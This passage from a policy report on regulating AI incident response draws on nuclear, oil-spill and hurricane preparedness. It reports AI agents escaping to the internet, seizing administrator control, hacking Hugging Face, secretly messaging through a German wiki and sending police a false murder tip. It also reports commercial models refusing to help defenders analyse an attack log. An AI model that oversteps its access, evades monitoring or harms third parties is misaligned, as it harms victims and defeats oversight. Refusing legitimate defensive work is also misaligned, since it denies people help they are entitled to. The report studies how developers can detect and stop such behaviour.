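The process starts with a limit, such as a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. Experts then work out how a model could cause that damage and estimate the probability of each step. They use this analysis to choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable level of protection that the developer must have in place when the sign appears. In the paper's invented example, the sign is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and the protection is a specified level of security. If the developer cannot provide the protection, it must stop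 development until it can.

Under this scheme, a more capable model needs more protection to stay within the same limit. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to work out how much more, because nobody can reliably convert a test score into a probability of harm.

For the same reason, Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely less on the numbers. They recommend that companies set limits on risk and use them to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. Companies would then decide whether to go ahead mainly by testing for those capabilities, because the tests are more dependable than estimates of risk. A company that exceeded a risk limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but would not automatically have to stop.

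### The NRC's safety goals

American nuclear regulators have used numerical goals in a similar way for forty years. Hossein Nourbakhsh's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (NRC, 2025) recounts that regulators at first licensed reactors without stating how much risk they were accepting. They had no method for calculating that risk until a study in 1975.

In 1986, the year it declined to require a minimum dose saving at Shoreham, the Commission adopted two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Americans then had roughly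 a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first objective allows a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

These objectives do not determine whether an emergency plan passes. The Commission wrote that the objectives did not replace its regulations and could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. In 1987 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended using them to judge whether the regulations were adequate, not whether a particular plant was. NRC staff later noted that the objectives had mainly influenced how the agency analysed proposed rules and improvements to existing plants. An emergency plan still needed a finding of reasonable assurance.

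The Commission left sabotage out of an earlier 1983 version of the goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. This is an awkward precedent for AI because much of the danger comes from people who deliberately misuse a model or from a system that might work around its controls.

### How much the response plan must contribute

A limit on overall risk does not specify how much of the protection the response plan must provide. Suppose a regulator limits each developer to an average of one death a year from a kind of accident that would kill 1,000 people if nobody responded. The average number of deaths a year is the yearly chance of the accident, times 1,000, times the share of those deaths that the response fails to prevent.

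| Yearly chance of an accident | Average deaths a year without a response | Share of harm the response must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | None |

A developer that estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident would meet the limit without any response plan. That might be acceptable if the estimate were reliable. But if the true chance were 1 in 100, the developer would cause ten deaths a year on average, and it would have no plan because, by its own estimate, it didn't need one to meet the limit.

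The NRC's advisory committee faced a similar difficulty in 1980. It wanted the chance of a large-scale fuel melt to be below 1 in 10,000 a year, but doubted that anyone could show with confidence that the chance was much lower than that, given threats such as earthquakes and sabotage. It therefore proposed a second limit, on the chance of a large release of radioactive material once the fuel had melted. In 1987 it recommended that this chance be less than 1 in 10.

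An AI regulator could copy this by requiring that at most one in ten serious losses of control harm anyone outside the company. A developer would then need a response plan good enough to meet that limit, even if it thought a loss of control was so unlikely that its overall risk already looked low.

The separate limits would still have to be consistent with one another. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a melt each year and a 1 in 10 chance of a release after one, a reactor would have a large release once in 100,000 years on average. The Commission's guideline was less than once in a million years. The committee's 1 in 10 figure also covered the plant's containment, not how well officials would protect residents after a release, so even the nuclear industry offers no ready-made figure for a response plan.

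### Estimates that companies can adjust

Risk estimates for AI rest mostly on expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and what is vulnerable. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if one that is too high would force it to stop.

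They suggest having separate assessors estimate the risk at separate steps. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and so on through production and release. A company would find it harder to steer the result because no assessor would know what total the company needed.

But small errors in the same direction multiply. If five assessors each give their step a 20% chance of success, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of a successful attack is about 1 in 3,100. If each says 30%, it is about 1 in 410. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 20% over 30% for such a step, yet the choice changes the result nearly eightfold.

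A company can also lower its apparent risk by choosing what to count. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards from rocket launches: debris, toxic releases and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which left the permitted total about the same. If an AI developer divided cyberattacks into ten categories and applied the same limit to each, it could allow itself ten times the risk.

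Companies can misuse these numbers without meaning to. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, makes this complaint about the risk targets that British companies base on HSE's figures. Those companies work in an industry with far more accident data than AI has.

A regulator can still declare a risk intolerable without a precise estimate. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, Britain's categories apply whether or not anyone can quantify the risk. If tests showed that a model readily helped novices to make a dangerous pathogen, a regulator could refuse its release without first agreeing on how many would try. However, this loses the main attraction of a numerical limit, which is that the developer knows in advance exactly where the limit is.

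### Numbers for the response alone

A regulator can set numbers for an incident response without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Collman and colleagues asked what Google DeepMind would do after a warning that a model was being deceptive, and how quickly. A regulator could require a developer to state how many minutes it would take to get from the first alert to the shutdown, and from the shutdown to the first call to an affected company.

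The developer should be required to have the ability to act this fast, as in the American rule on nuclear sirens. Staff could then take longer when a sudden shutdown would do more harm than good.

Rehearsals can test such a requirement. If a night team stops the model in time in 29 out of 29 realistic drills, a regulator can be 95% confident that the team would succeed at least 90% of the time. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take about 300 drills without a failure. Showing by the same method that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

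The regulator still has to choose the time limit, and could base it on what the model can do. If tests show that an agent would need two hours to copy itself to computers outside the company, a thirty-minute limit leaves a reasonable margin, but the four hours that Model D's developer needed would be too long. The next model might need only twenty minutes, so the developer would have to repeat the test before each release.

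## Judging by exercises and real incidents

A timed drill tests how fast a team can shut a model down. A regulator could judge the rest of a developer's preparations similarly, reading the plan to learn what was supposed to happen but giving most weight to what staff did in rehearsals and real incidents.

### The case for watching people respond

On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the public internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact with an outside service, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

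A regulator who had read OpenAI's plan beforehand would probably have given the company credit for the automatic stop. A regulator comparing developers would have ranked OpenAI above any rival without one. OpenAI had also written a safety case for the run. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only triggering the stop could show whether it worked, and a rehearsal on a harmless run might have revealed the fault at almost no cost.

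Rehearsals and incidents also expose problems that nobody thought to write down. In July, Hugging Face's staff were investigating the attack on their company and wanted AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models they tried first refused, because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could download and run themselves, and Hugging Face now advises other companies to have one ready before an incident. Few reviewers would have noticed that a plan lacked such a model, but a realistic exercise would have exposed the problem within hours.

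Judging developers by exercises and real incidents is also fairer to those that write badly. A developer with a two-page plan and a night team that reliably shuts a model down in eight minutes is better prepared than one with a ninety-page plan and a team that needs three hours.

### How nuclear plants rehearse

Every two years, the operator of each American nuclear plant holds a full exercise with the state and local governments around the plant. Controllers give participants instrument readings and messages from a scenario they have not seen. Plant staff classify the emergency and call the authorities, and officials decide whom to evacuate. NRC inspectors watch the operator, and FEMA evaluators watch the governments. Operators hold smaller drills in between.

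The NRC requires plants to vary their exercises because staff learn what to expect. If every exercise ended in a large release of radiation, staff would start recommending evacuation before the readings justified it. Over eight years, the scenarios must include an attack on the plant, an emergency that becomes severe very quickly, and one with little or no release.

FEMA grades the failings it finds by seriousness. A Level 1 finding is a failing that could keep FEMA from concluding that the public would be protected, and the authorities normally have 120 days to correct it. A Level 2 finding is a failing that also needs correction but does not by itself endanger the public.

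The operator then has to criticise its own performance, and NRC inspectors compare its critique with what they saw. A mistake the operator missed can count against it more than one it identified and began to correct. An AI regulator could easily copy this method. It can watch only a few drills a year, so it depends on developers to recognise their own mistakes in the others.

### The NRC's performance indicators

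In 2000 the NRC also began to score emergency preparedness with three indicators. An operator whose score falls below a cut-off gets extra inspections.

| Indicator | What the NRC counts | First cut-off | Second cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill and exercise performance | Classifications, notifications and recommendations for protecting the public that staff made correctly and on time over two years | 90% | 70% |
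| Participation | Key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event over two years | 80% | 60% |
| Alert system reliability | Siren tests that succeeded over one year | 94% | 90% |

The agency refused to set a minimum dose saving, but it did set numerical cut-offs for performance. It could do so because operators test sirens and classify simulated emergencies often enough to produce a meaningful percentage, and each attempt can be judged right or wrong. The cut-offs do not decide whether a plant keeps its licence.

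Residents need a plant's staff to get all three tasks right, but the plant can meet the first indicator's 90% cut-off even if staff do this in far fewer than 90% of emergencies. Suppose they get each task right 90% of the time, and a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more likely. They would get all three right in only 73% of emergencies.

In 2023 the NRC gave performance a larger role in a new rule, 10 CFR 50.160, for small modular reactors and other new designs. An operator may show in drills and exercises that its staff can do the necessary jobs, such as assessing a release and choosing protective actions, instead of meeting the sixteen planning standards. The operator sets its own performance objectives and keeps the results for inspectors. It also calculates how far from the reactor people might need protection. If that distance does not extend past the site boundary,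 the NRC does not require a separate radiological plan for the neighbours. Operators of the existing large plants cannot use the rule. No small modular reactor was in commercial operation in the United States when the rule took effect, so there was no operating experience to judge it by. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so some of these requirements may not last.

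A rule like this would suit AI, because a regulator could leave the methods to the developer and judge the results. But the choice of objectives matters a lot. If OpenAI's objective had been to acknowledge every serious alert within five minutes, its staff would have met it on 20 September.

### The Shoreham exercise of 1986

On 13 February 1986 LILCO rehearsed its emergency plan for the Shoreham plant, using its own employees and contractors in roles that county officials would normally fill. The county and the state then argued before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board that the exercise had gone too badly for the plant to get a licence. The board's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988) followed four months of hearings, with 34 witnesses and nearly 8,700 pages of transcript.

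The board had no pass mark to apply. The Commission had told it to consider only complaints that could establish a "fundamental flaw" in the plan, meaning a failing that ruled out a finding of reasonable assurance. LILCO proposed a stricter definition, in which a flaw was fundamental only if it was pervasive, it would have substantially affected public safety in a real emergency, and the company could not readily fix it with training, equipment or simple changes to the plan.

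The judges agreed that a flaw had to be serious and pervasive, but rejected the condition about repairs. They reasoned that how easy a flaw is to repair affects only how much work the company has to do, and doesn't make residents any safer before the repair is made.

A plan could still pass the test with poor results. Observers told LILCO's responders that sirens had failed in three places, and drivers went out to warn residents by loudspeaker. The drivers took 70, 78 and 90 minutes, and in the slowest case covered only about half the area. FEMA called the times excessive but classified them as a problem that does not affect public health and safety.

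The board judged failures of communication more severely because they kept recurring. LILCO's responders did not pass information reliably to one another, gave the public confusing and conflicting messages, and gave reporters wrong information. The board said that an isolated lapse of this kind would not have been a fundamental flaw. It also found flaws in training and in how promptly LILCO sent out its traffic directors. LILCO could not have a full-power licence until it corrected these flaws.

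Judges can fail a plan on a qualitative test if they have watched people carry it out or can question those who did. LILCO had written procedures for communications, and someone who only read them might have found them satisfactory.

But the decision came almost two years after the exercise, and in that time an AI developer would have replaced its models several times. Later that year, in November 1988, the NRC's appeal board narrowed the earlier board's definition to something close to what LILCO had wanted. LILCO had held a second exercise that June, and FEMA found in its favour. If the company had really corrected its faults, the exercises had served their purpose.

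### Response reliability

A regulator may want to know how likely a response is to work, as well as whether it worked on one particular day. In *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness* (2008), Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, argued that governments tended to measure preparedness by counting plans, equipment and money spent, from which they could not tell how well a response would go. He wanted them to estimate "response reliability", the probability that responders can deliver what an incident of a given kind and size requires.

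In *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (2010), Jackson, Kay Sullivan Faith and Henry Willis worked out a method for judging how reliable a response would be, using a release of chlorine gas as an example. Analysts list the tasks in the response and the ways each could fail, then estimate how likely and how damaging each failure would be. For example, a shortage of ambulances would limit the response, while a failure to receive the call for help would prevent it entirely.

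The same reasoning applies to Model D's developer. Suppose it has replaced the slow 3% limit with better monitoring and wants to know how often its night team would stop a misbehaving agent within thirty minutes. The figures in this table are invented, and each applies only if the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert in time | 95% |
| The person on duty sees the alert promptly | 95% |
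| That person recognises that the agent has to be stopped | 70% |
| The team leader orders the stop without waiting for approval | 90% |
| The shutdown command works | 90% |
| All five steps succeed | 51% |

Four of the five steps look fairly good, but the whole response would fail about half the time. The developer can also use the calculation to decide what to improve. Raising the reliability of monitoring from 95% to 99% would raise the overall success rate only to 53%. Training staff to recognise a dangerous alert, so that the third step succeeded 90% of the time, would raise it to 66%.

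An automatic stop would help more, because it does not depend on the staff. If it worked 80% of the time after an alert, and the team remained as a backup, the total would rise to 86%. This assumes the automatic stop and the team fail for unrelated reasons. If both used the same shutdown command, a fault in that command would disable both, so the gain would be smaller.

Jackson's definition includes the size of the incident. One person on duty may be able to investigate one alert in ten minutes but not forty alerts at once. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents. A regulator should therefore ask for two estimates, one for a single agent and one for a large group.

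A developer can check these estimates in rehearsals, for example by sending staff fifty realistic alerts, some of them false, and counting how many they judge correctly. The method's main weakness is that analysts can include only failures they have thought of. An analyst at Hugging Face would probably have listed "investigate the logs" as a step without considering that the AI models might refuse to help.

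### Where OpenAI's response broke down

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is detailed enough to show which steps failed before and after the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

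An internal service that the agents were using failed late on 4 July, and another alert followed the next day. This time responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were, and similar tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

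The monitoring worked on 27 June, but staff misjudged what it had found. On 5 July they recognised a serious problem and contained part of it, then restarted too soon. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these weeks as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* pointed out that OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in the full report that they "could" have.

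Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than eleven days after the agents had got back online, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside the company's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later, by which time the agents had gained further access. On 20 July investigators found the connection with Hugging Face and informed that company. OpenAI told the public a day later (OpenAI, 2026). By 23 July staff reported shutting down all work with the family of experimental models involved, but on 29 July they found one more version running.

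OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It may well be right, but the events of 27 June show that an alert is not enough. It may matter more that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

OpenAI published that rule on 26 August. Less than four weeks later, on 20 September, staff took about 150 minutes to stop the run. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the improvements made since July had not been sufficient. The alert may not have been serious enough to trigger the 30-minute rule. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found that its monitoring had underrated the severity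 of some similar cases. When an agent failed to get the information it was seeking, OpenAI sometimes assumed that the agent had not reached the outside service. If that happened here, the failure again occurred when staff interpreted the alert.

### Four timelines

The stages of a response can go very differently within one incident. The table gives the dates for four events.

| Event | When it happened | Detected | Stopped | Those affected informed | Made public |
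|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July, after agents got online on 8 July | By Hugging Face, 13–16 July; OpenAI found the link on 20 July | Hugging Face had removed the intruder by 16 July; OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July | 20 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July; by OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | Apparently over before OpenAI noticed | 10 September | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |
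| OpenAI's automatic stop fails | 20 September | About 12 minutes after the agent's first contact | About two and a half hours after the alert | Unclear | 25 September |
| Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip | By early August | By early August | Unclear | More than two months after Anthropic knew | By early October |

The Medicare dates come from Mediafax and the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI discovered the event after 54 days, during a review of its models' past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days later. Australian officials said the agent had not seen any individual's personal data. OpenAI may have needed part of those 30 days to work out what the agent had done, but it could have given the government a provisional warning on the first day.

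The dates for the false tip are less certain. TRT Haber, a Turkish news channel, reported that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police an invented murder report, and that the company knew for more than two months before telling the police. If so, this is the worst delay in the table, because correcting a false tip takes one phone call. Days after Anthropic disclosed the case, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ordered developers to report such incidents to the federal government immediately.

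OpenAI looks best in how it informed Hugging Face, which it did on the day it made the connection. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack and had published an account of it, so OpenAI had little reason to wait and little chance of keeping its part secret. In the Medicare case, nobody outside the company seems to have been asking questions, and OpenAI took much longer. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but a regulator should look closely at how developers behave when the victim hasn't noticed anything.

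The UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual transfers of data on 28 July during one of its own tests of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. On 20 September OpenAI needed more than twice as long. The institute may have had a simpler system to shut down, so an hour is not a fair limit for OpenAI, but the difference is a reason to ask why OpenAI took longer.

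### What the outside reviewers examined

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, which is more than most companies do after an embarrassing failure. The review appeared on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

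The review is good evidence about the agents but gives a regulator little evidence about OpenAI's response. The reviewers set out to understand how the agents had behaved, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the investigation, also noted that the company had chosen the period. Those seven days include the attack but leave out the decision on 27 June not to stop the test, the work on 5 July and everything staff did after the alert on 19 July. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of these events.

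METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records of the agents' actions, and interview staff. The interviews would matter most for judging a response, because logs show when an employee acknowledged an alert, but investigators would have to ask the employee why the run continued for another two hours.

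### Staged rehearsals and selective disclosure

People rehearse under better conditions than they would face in a real emergency. They usually know the date of a full nuclear exercise well in advance, though not necessarily the scenario, so they arrive rested and expecting trouble. The people who write the scenario also decide how fast events develop, which was part of the problem Witt's firm found at Indian Point. The 1980 guidance called for some exercises at night and some without warning, but it is hard to surprise several counties at once.

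AI developers can hold surprise drills much more cheaply. A regulator could send a realistic false alert at 3 am and time the response without the public noticing. Shutting down a product that millions of people use would be expensive, so most drills would have to stop just short of a shutdown or use a copy of the system. California may soon make such tests routine. Stan reported that the governor ordered state officials on 18 September to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

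Staff might still take a false alert more seriously than a real one. If they know that the regulator sends false alerts, they have a good reason to respond quickly to every alert, which is useful, but they may also learn to recognise the false ones. The regulator would have to vary the false alerts and compare the results with how staff handled real alerts in the same months.

Real incidents are better evidence than exercises about the situations they cover, but developers largely decide which incidents the public hears about. OpenAI's agents had also used a small German wiki to exchange messages, and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company kept quiet about this for weeks. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers' suggestion that OpenAI had known about the wiki by June, and asked why the company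 had not disclosed it. The next day, Reuters (2026) reported in *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* that outside investigators had found the agents had used more than ten other websites in unauthorised ways.

According to Paubox's *OpenAI agent took over a small German wiki for three months*, OpenAI said it treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because the attack affected other companies' systems. It treated the wiki takeover as research into misbehaving models. The wiki's owner might have classified the takeover differently. OpenAI said on 5 September that it was past time to define standards for disclosing such incidents.

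The incidents developers have described are also a small part of the total. Fladgate cites a report by Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds. Most may be trivial, but a regulator cannot use a few dozen accounts, mostly chosen by the developers, to work out how often a developer responds well.

A simple count of incidents would also penalise the companies that look for them. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* notes that Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and found that its models had broken into three organisations, beginning as early as April. Its record had looked clean at the end of June because nobody had checked. Before a regulator gives a developer credit for having no incidents, it should ask which records the developer searched, for which months, and how the developer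 would have recognised an incident.

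## Does an approved plan predict a good response?

A regulator often has to judge a developer before it has had any incident worth examining, with little evidence except the plan. The sociologist Lee Clarke thinks that some plans reveal almost nothing about what would happen in a disaster. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he called them "fantasy documents". He says organisations write them for disasters that nobody has experience of handling, and use them to persuade the public that experts have the danger under control.

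One of his examples is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out who would replace officials as they died. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) recalls that members of Congress wondered which survivors would be writing letters or paying bills. Another is the evacuation of Long Island after a nuclear accident, the subject of the Shoreham dispute.

### The Exxon Valdez plan

Clarke developed the idea while studying the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On 24 March 1989, the tanker ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and lost nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, a company owned by seven oil companies, was responsible for the first response. As Clarke (1989) recounts in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Alyeska had a 248-page plan, perhaps two-thirds of it maps and lists of equipment. State regulators had insisted that the plan cover a spill of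 200,000 barrels. Alyeska gave such a spill two pages and called it "highly unlikely".

The Exxon Valdez spilled about 260,000 barrels, so the regulators had chosen roughly the right size. Alyeska's other assumptions were much further out.

| | Alyeska's plan for 200,000 barrels | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots and low waves | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles per hour |
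| Floating barriers around the ship | In place within about 5 hours | In place after about 35 hours |
| Chemicals to disperse the oil | Probably on site within 9 to 17 hours | 4,000 gallons on hand, when the job needed nearly 500,000 |
| Coordination | All agencies work together and communicate perfectly | Nobody wanted to make important decisions alone |

The only barge that could carry the barriers was awaiting replacement, and workers had unloaded it. Reloading it delayed its arrival by ten hours. Alyeska had also expected to recover 65% of the oil, 50% at sea and 15% from the shore. The 2010 article *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* says that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered even 20%.

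That article also explains how to recognise a fantasy document. People who write one promise more than anyone can deliver, ignore both history and the people who know the subject, and apply assumptions from a small accident to a large one with little change. The Alyeska plan fits this description well. Alyeska even assumed lighter winds for the large spill than for one a fiftieth of its size. A working plan, by contrast, relies on things that somebody has already done in similar conditions.

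Many people in Alaska disagreed with Clarke and thought Alyeska had a sound strategy but carried it out badly. The sea was calm for two days, and a loaded barge and a full stock of chemicals might have made a large difference. Clarke doubts this, because the slick was spreading too fast for any amount of barrier to contain. Local fishermen protected one salmon hatchery, at Sawmill Bay. When neither Exxon nor the state put barriers around it, the fishermen pooled their money and bought some from as far away as Japan.

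Guillén objects that Clarke sometimes treats fantasy documents as harmless and sometimes argues that they make people less careful. A regulator needs to know which is true, because if they do make people less careful, approving a bad plan could be worse than having no plan. Guillén suspects that fantasy documents add to the danger, but thinks the book doesn't support this well enough. He also notes that Clarke describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

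Clarke chose his cases because the plans were implausible, so the cases show that regulators can approve a hopeless plan, but not how often they do.

### Nursing homes with approved plans

American nursing homes offer a fairer test, because they weren't chosen for having bad plans. Federal rules require each home to have a written plan for all potential emergencies and to train its staff to carry it out. State inspectors check both. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, the federal health department's (HHS) Office of Inspector General compared inspection results with what had happened in 20 homes (*Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness and Response During Recent Hurricanes*, 2006). The office visited another 24 homes for *Gaps Continue to Exist in Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2012).

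| | Hurricanes, 2004–2005 | Floods, hurricanes and wildfires, 2007–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes nationwide that met the rule on plans | 94% | 92% |
| Homes nationwide that met the rule on training | 80% | 72% |
| Homes visited | 20 | 24 |
| Visited homes that reported trouble | 20, with problems of some kind | 17, with substantial challenges |

Inspectors had approved the plans of all 20 homes in the first study. Thirteen of the homes evacuated, and five of those found that the vehicles they had booked were unavailable. One home left for a campground before Hurricane Rita with a plan that mentioned packing food but not water or medicine. The drive should have taken two hours but took 19, in temperatures above 100°F. Two vans broke down, and none of the drivers had a map. Everybody survived, though several residents needed treatment for cuts and bedsores.

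The inspector general's office picked the homes deliberately, to get a mix of sizes, owners and inspection records, and warned that the results do not apply to nursing homes in general. The second study included only homes whose administrator and director of nursing had been there during the disaster and still had their jobs, which may have excluded some of the worst-run homes.

The studies show that an approved plan doesn't guarantee a smooth response, but approval may still help predict one. Suppose homes with approved plans responded badly 30% of the time and the others 60%. Approval would then be quite informative, but because 94% of homes had it, nearly nine in ten bad responses would still come from homes with approved plans. To measure predictive validity, meaning how well a score given in advance forecasts what happens later, the office would have had to compare homes that passed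 with homes that failed. Inspectors had faulted the plans of 155 homes in the Gulf states in 2004 and 2005, so there may have been enough of them in the hurricanes' paths to attempt the comparison.

Still, the approvals probably meant little. The federal rule requires a plan to cover missing residents, but the HHS Office of Inspector General found that 12 of the 24 plans in its second study did not, and one of those didn't cover fire either. Inspectors had not faulted any of the 12, although they may have seen different versions of the plans. Officials in five of the seven states said they did not train inspectors to assess emergency plans. One home stood on a flood plain but had no procedure for floods, a gap that a careful reader could have found with a map.

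The second study came close to testing whether better plans lead to better responses. The office checked each plan against a federal list of 70 recommended tasks and found that the plans covered between 19 and 57 of them. But it did not publish a comparison showing whether the seven homes that avoided substantial trouble had plans that covered more tasks than those of the other seventeen. The office reported that none of the seventeen had joined a communitywide drill before the disaster, but it gave no figure for the seven, so we can't tell whether drills helped.

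In a later study, *Nursing Homes Reported Wide-Ranging Challenges Preparing for Public Health Emergencies*, the same office estimated that 77% of homes had difficulty preparing for emergencies, although most met the federal requirements. Staffing and transport were still the main worries.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Unlike Alyeska, which assumed good weather, the planners for New Orleans prepared for a severe storm. In July 2004 FEMA brought about 300 officials together in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an invented storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, water poured over the levees, filled New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city. Far fewer people died than in the scenario, and the levees broke in several places, which the scenario had not included. But the officials had foreseen most of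 the problems they would face, including that perhaps 100,000 residents had no car.

The plan was unfinished when Katrina arrived. The exercise produced a draft in January 2005 that left important matters for later meetings. Senators investigating the disaster heard that FEMA had postponed one meeting because it could not find about $15,000 for travel. In April 2005 Louisiana's transport department became responsible for evacuating people who had no transport of their own. Its head later told Senate investigators that the department had done nothing to prepare for this.

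On the Monday Katrina struck, FEMA's director promised the governor 500 buses, but FEMA did not ask the federal transport department for them until early on Wednesday. Thousands of people waited for days in the Superdome stadium and the convention centre, short of food and water.

This is weak evidence against exercises, because the officials identified the right problem more than a year in advance and the agencies then did not do the work. Some participants thought the exercise had helped with boat rescues and emergency medical care, where they had made more progress on the plan. A regulator who judged Louisiana by how realistic its exercise was would have been too optimistic, and would have learned much more by asking in the summer of 2005 which company would supply the buses.

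### Fukushima

Japan had plans, annual drills and an emergency centre about 5 kilometres from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, officials from the government, the towns and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), were supposed to direct the response from this centre. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that they could not, because the earthquake had cut the centre's power and most of its communications, and damaged roads kept many officials away. The building also had no filters to keep out radioactive material, so the officials who had reached it had to leave within days. Government auditors had pointed out the lack of filters in 2009.

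Planners had prepared to evacuate people within at most 10 kilometres of the plant. The government extended the zone from 3 kilometres to 10 and then to 20 in less than a day. When the first order went out, only about a fifth of the people in the plant's host town knew about the accident.

Staff at the seven hospitals and the nursing homes in the 20-kilometre zone had to find vehicles and beds largely on their own. Patients from Futaba Hospital spent about ten hours on buses and ended up in a school without proper medical equipment. The commission counted 60 deaths among hospital and nursing home patients by the end of March, caused by the evacuation and not by radiation. Some of these patients would probably have been safer staying put for a few days with food, staff and medicine. Several nursing home administrators in the American studies had kept their residents in place during hurricanes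 for this reason.

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, Japan's regulator, had accepted all of these arrangements. In 2006 a separate advisory body began bringing the emergency guidelines closer to international standards, and the agency objected, partly because it feared new precautions would alarm residents. The annual drills did not include a severe accident combined with a natural disaster, and the commission thought they had become a formality. The commission had hindsight, but the 2006 objection and the 2009 audit came before the accident. The agency's approval was a poor guide because admitting the plans were inadequate would have embarrassed the agency as well as TEPCO.

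### Cases in which preparation helped

TEPCO had made one very useful preparation. After a 2007 earthquake jammed the door of the emergency response room at another of its plants, the company built earthquake-resistant emergency buildings at its plants. The one at Fukushima opened in 2010, about eight months before the disaster, and the plant's manager and his staff ran their response from it. TEPCO's president told the parliamentary commission that he shuddered to think what would have happened without it.

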